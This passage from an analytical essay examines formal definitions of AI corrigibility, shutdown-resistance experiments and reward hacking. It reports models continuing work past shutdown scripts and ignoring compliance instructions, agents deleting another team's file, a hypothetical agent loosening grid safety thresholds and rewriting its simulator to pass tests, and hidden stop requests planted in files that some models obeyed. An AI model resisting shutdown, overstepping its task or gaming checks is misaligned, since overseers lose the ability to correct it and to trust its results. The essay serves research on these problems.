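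Thorstad does not offer his condition as a definition of corrigibility, and it would be too weak as one. A system could satisfy it while deleting the wrong files and ignoring every request to stop, as long as it stopped before causing an existential catastrophe. Simply telling the agent to obey in the right circumstances is not enough either, because the agent has to judge whether it is in them and may judge wrongly if it has a mistaken goal or false beliefs. An agent that stopped whenever its operators asked would avoid this problem, but its obedience would no longer depend on the circumstances.

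The table compares what the definitions require with the four informal requirements of 2015:

| Definition | Accepts correction or shutdown | Does not manipulate or deceive | Repairs safety measures or reports faults | New agents are corrigible too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, strict version | Yes, changes of policy | No | No | No |
| Carey and Everitt | Yes, shutdown | Only if it would affect requests for shutdown | Yes, as far as shutdown depends on it | Yes |
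| Thornley | Pays nothing to resist | Only if deception to avoid shutdown has a cost | No | No |
| Nayebi | Yes, waits for permission | Makes no false statements, but may stay silent | No, and penalizes some repairs | Yes, in the version with many steps |
| Hudson | Yes, through designated channels | Only if deception to block updates has a cost | No | Only in an extended version |
| Thorstad | Yes, in circumstances C | Only if it would prevent requests in C | Set aside | Set aside |

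All six definitions cover some form of the first requirement, shutdown, but none fully covers the second, which bans manipulation. A single variable can represent shutdown, but a formal ban on manipulation has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. Repair is easier to formalize than that ban, yet only Carey and Everitt's definition covers it, as a consequence of guaranteeing that a request for shutdown will succeed.

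### What shutdown experiments measure

Researchers who test AI models for shutdown resistance also have to define it, because they need a rule for counting cases. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems and a command for requesting the next one. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would run a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

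By this rule, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

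At first, the models' only clear instruction was to solve the problems. They were warned that a script would stop them, but they weren't asked to allow it. Under this rule, a model would score as resisting whether it valued its own survival or treated the script as an obstacle to its task.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate these explanations in 2025. By Thorstad's account, they added to the strengthened instructions that the way to shut down was to keep using the command. All three leading models they tested then stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when they were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. That is hard to explain if they were trying to survive, because the reason made it clearer that they would not.

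So the original rule probably measured how the models dealt with unclear or conflicting instructions, at least in these three cases. The result is still a concern, because people in an emergency may not have time to explain how to shut down and why, and Grok 4 often kept going after an instruction that most people would understand. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which continuing did no serious harm, so it gives little evidence of whether a model would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

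In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted an explicit request to stop into recordings of programming work and tested how seven models responded. A model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm who had sent it. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in conversations from developers' actual work.

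In separate tests without signatures, Biyani and colleagues also hid requests to stop in files and query results that the models read while working. These requests did not come from an operator, so here the mistake was to stop. The table gives the results for four of the models on the second set of tasks:

| Model | Did not comply with the operator, signature check available | Did not comply with the operator, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
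|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a signature check, Gemini would look much more corrigible than Fable if researchers had counted only failures to stop. But Gemini also stopped for most of the hidden requests, so anyone who could plant a sentence in a file could usually have stopped it. Corrigibility was meant to be acceptance of correction from an agent's own programmers. On these tasks, Fable's failure rate was 23.0% without a signature check and 0.0% with one, which suggests that it mostly failed to stop because it could not verify who was asking.

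These tests cover only part of the first informal requirement. The models had already received a shutdown request, so the tests could not show whether a model would try to keep people from sending one, hide a fault, or build another agent that ignores shutdown.

Even the rule for counting failures depends on a judgement about what corrigibility means. In 18.5% of the responses that Biyani and colleagues classified as failures in the developers' conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In another case, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine, then postponed shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. An employee who saved a file before leaving the building would hardly count as resisting an order to leave, unless the order was urgent.

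## What happens when a system optimizes a definition

A researcher who counts how often AI models ignore shutdown requests can tolerate a rule that misclassifies a few cases. Those errors matter more when a developer trains a model to score well by the same rule, because training favours whatever the rule counts as a success, even when the rule is wrong. Carnap's similarity requirement is enough for the researcher but may not be for the developer, since it only requires that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, and training for high scores may produce behaviour that falls in the remaining cases.

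Suppose a company has 100 plans for running a factory and gives each a safety score based on the accident reports it expects. For 99 plans, the score equals the plan's true value, which ranges from 1 to 99. The last plan makes reports so hard to file that nobody files any. It scores 100, but its true value is −100.

The score is accurate for 99 plans out of 100, so the flaw hardly matters to someone who picks a plan at random. An optimizer that examines every plan and picks the one with the highest score always picks the worst plan. The table shows what happens when the optimizer examines only a random sample of the plans.

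| Plans examined | Average score of the plan it picks | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| 6 | 86.6 | 74.6 |
| 20 | 96.2 | 56.2 |
| 50 | 99.0 | −1.0 |
| 100 | 100.0 | −100.0 |

A little searching helps because it finds better plans and will probably miss the bad one. With more searching, the score keeps rising but the true value collapses.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the familiar version to Marilyn Strathern: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a curve like the one in the table. When they optimized AI systems against a learned model of human preferences,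 "true" performance, as judged by another fixed model that stood in for people, rose, peaked and then fell.

### Which errors matter

Many errors are harmless. If the company had given the plan worth 40 a score of 10, the optimizer would have made the same choice. Underrating the best plan would also do little harm, as long as another plan is nearly as good. Errors do damage when they overrate a bad plan so much that it beats the good ones, and a search for the highest score selects for this kind of error.

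The size of the error matters too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof that if no option's score is off by more than ε, the option an optimizer picks is worth at most 2ε less than the best one. For example, suppose every score is within 3 points of the truth and the best plan is worth 99. That plan scores at least 96, and the winning plan scores at least as much, so the winning plan is worth at least 93. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives a similar bound for an agent that acts over many steps. If its utility function is off by at most ε at each step and γ is its discount rate, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is the discounted sum of a 2ε loss at every step.

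The definition given to an optimizer can therefore be imperfect, as long as its error stays small on every option the optimizer can reach. This is hard to check, because people can test only some of the options. Someone who tests ten of the factory plans at random has a 90% chance of missing the bad one.

How much harm a search does also depends on how common very large errors are. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as large errors become more common relative to large true values, strong optimization first becomes useless and then harmful.

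### True names

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that some definitions keep matching the intended concept no matter how hard a system optimizes for them. He called such a definition the *true name* of the concept.

He starts with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails, it made many tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel. Neither number nor weight was the true name of what the planners wanted.

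His example of success concerns a device that leaks radio signals. Its designers want the signals to reveal nothing about a secret inside. Requiring zero correlation between signal and secret is not enough. Suppose the secret X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the signal is X². The correlation is zero, yet anyone who receives the signal learns whether X is 0. A better requirement is that the *mutual information* be zero. This is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In this example it is about 0.92. If it is zero, the signal and the secret are statistically independent, so no analysis of the signal can reveal anything about the secret.

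Wentworth takes this as proof that true names exist. He expects them to be easy to recognize, because a definition that works everywhere should turn up in many settings. The real test is to show, by proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect. Turing's definition of computability does well by these standards, since logicians arrived at the same class of functions from several different definitions and nobody has found a counterexample.

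Even a true name protects people only if they apply it to the right quantities. Suppose the secret is 0 or 1, the device's power use is randomly 0 (low) or 1 (high), and the radio signal is 1 exactly when the secret and the power use differ. The signal and the power use each have zero mutual information with the secret, but someone who observes both can work out the secret. Similarly, derivability may be the true name of first-order validity, but it is not the true name of good mathematics. A program rewarded for derivations in a sound proof system can never profit from an invalid argument, though it can still produce endless trivial derivations.

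Wentworth accepts that people can succeed without a true name. Markets and reputations solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a robust mathematical theory of either. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on such success with AI, because he expects failures that look fine at first. He would like a true name for corrigibility, among other concepts, but none of the definitions proposed so far qualifies, because each leaves behaviour that an optimizer could exploit.

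### When nobody can game a proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. They call the two reward functions *hackable* if some policy does strictly better than another by the proxy but strictly worse by the true reward. Otherwise, raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

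Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, when the true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

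That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy is to clean only the attic, and another is to always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times out of ten. The attic-only policy scores higher on the proxy, 1 to 0.9, but lower on the true reward, 1 to 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies being considered exactly as the true reward does or value them all equally. The result applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy along with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. It still holds when the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

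The reason is that a policy's value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, so each reward function is like an evenly sloping plane above a map of the policies. Unless two planes slope in the same direction, some change of policy will raise the value under one reward function and lower it under the other.

If there are finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, like the one that leaves out the kitchen. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the policies all lie on a single line on the map, because a reward function can then only rank them in one order, rank them in the reverse order, or treat them all as equal.

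Taken literally, the main theorem leaves almost no room for the differences Carnap allowed. But it counts reversals of any size, and ones that an optimizer would probably never encounter. A policy that solves climate change might score badly at washing dishes, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

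Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy on which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and count optimizing the proxy as hacking only if it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose the factory's flawed plan were worth 60 instead of −100. The score would still be hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, since it ranks this plan above better ones. But if the base policy is to pick a plan at random, which is worth about 50, choosing the flawed plan would not count as hacking.

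*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the main theorem to errors in an agent's model of the world, which can lead to bad choices even if the reward function is perfect. It also gives a guarantee for cases where small reversals are tolerable. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.001. If the agent looks about 10 steps ahead, a policy cannot score more than 0.1 higher than another in the model while being more than 0.1 worse in reality. If it looks about 100 steps ahead, this margin grows to 10, out of a possible total of 100.

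*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result about objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent manages an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers can forbid this once they have thought of it, but there are too many possible failures to list.

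Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains a vast amount of information about what people want. The objective has to identify many safe outcomes, because the agent may be unable to reach any particular one. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, carries no information about the rest. This is a strong assumption, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others.

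### How often AI agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

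OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the models faced the same scenarios, so flaws in the tasks cannot explain the differences, and whether a system exploits a bad definition depends on the system as well as the definition.

Gray Swan also had to define cheating. Its test covers tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The rates therefore measure more than how often agents exploit a flawed formula.

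### Systems that learn their concepts

Thorstad doubts that this problem will grow into a catastrophe. He accepts that simple agents exploit simple formulas. For example, an agent rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But he sees no reason to assume that much more capable systems will need their goals written as formulas, because language models already learn from text what people mean and value. If he is right, a formal definition of corrigibility could help people analyse AI systems even if no system ever optimizes it.

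Gray Swan's results partly support him. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats, although nobody has a complete formula for cheating. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also learned its concepts from data, cheated in most runs. Evidently, a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it as intended.

Training also needs a score, even if no person writes the formula. A model of human preferences can learn to reward what looks good to people instead of what is good. Developers also use automatic checkers, which sometimes accept wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking to this kind of training. Suppose a checker at first accepts 50 correct answers and 5 wrong ones out of 100, and later accepts 60 correct and 20 wrong. Wrong answers now make up a quarter of those the checker accepts, but the system has still improved because it gives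 more correct answers. Under the definition, the system is hacking the reward only if it gives fewer correct answers while the checker accepts more answers overall.

So the question of fit remains when concepts are learned from data, but it applies to a learned formula instead of a written one. This reply does not refute Thorstad's main point, because cheating on ordinary tasks is very different from accepting a catastrophe to achieve a goal.

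### Optimizing less hard

A system can also avoid the worst errors of a rough proxy by not searching for the highest score. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction of a set of options that people trust on the whole. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. In the factory example, picking at random from the 20 highest-scoring plans gives an average true value of 80.5, compared with 48.5 for a random plan and −100 for the highest-scoring plan.

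Marklund and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' law. No matter how little information designers can supply, there is a proxy that improves on the starting point if the agent optimizes it gently enough, provided that the possible starting policies are not all equally good. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a trained model close to the original.

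Anyone optimizing a proxy still has to know when to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases. Finding it requires some way to estimate the true reward, which the proxy alone does not provide.

This method can also fail when a rare disaster is bad enough. Choosing at random among the top 20 plans makes the flawed plan five times as likely to be picked as choosing among all 100. If that plan were worth −10,000, the average value of the top 20 would fall from 80.5 to about −415. Mild optimization also doesn't remove every unwanted tendency, since some of Turner's theorems about power also apply to quantilizers and to agents that settle for a good enough result.

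### How much fidelity each use needs

A definition can include too much or too little, and a proof may tolerate one of these errors but not the other. Turing's definition includes methods that nobody has time to carry out, which does not weaken his proof that no method decides validity. Leaving out even one effective method could have ruined the proof. The opposite is true when proving that a particular AI system is corrigible by showing that it meets a definition. That definition can leave out some corrigible systems, but it must not include any that are not corrigible.

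The harm from prediction errors depends on how frequent and how serious they are. A formula that forecasts badly for one student in a hundred is still useful for the other 99, and using it does not make students like that one more common.

Similarly, an imperfect measure can be good enough until people or systems start trying to change the result. The factory's safety score may work well for plans that managers wrote without considering the score. Once their bonuses depend on it, somebody may think of discouraging accident reports.

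A definition used for optimization must not greatly overrate any option the system can reach, although it can underrate many of them. A more capable system can reach more options, so a definition that works for one system may fail for its successor. For instance, Nayebi's formula for truthfulness gives the maximum score to an agent that tells people nothing. This would do little harm in an audit of agents that report everything, but an agent trained to maximize the score could learn to say nothing.
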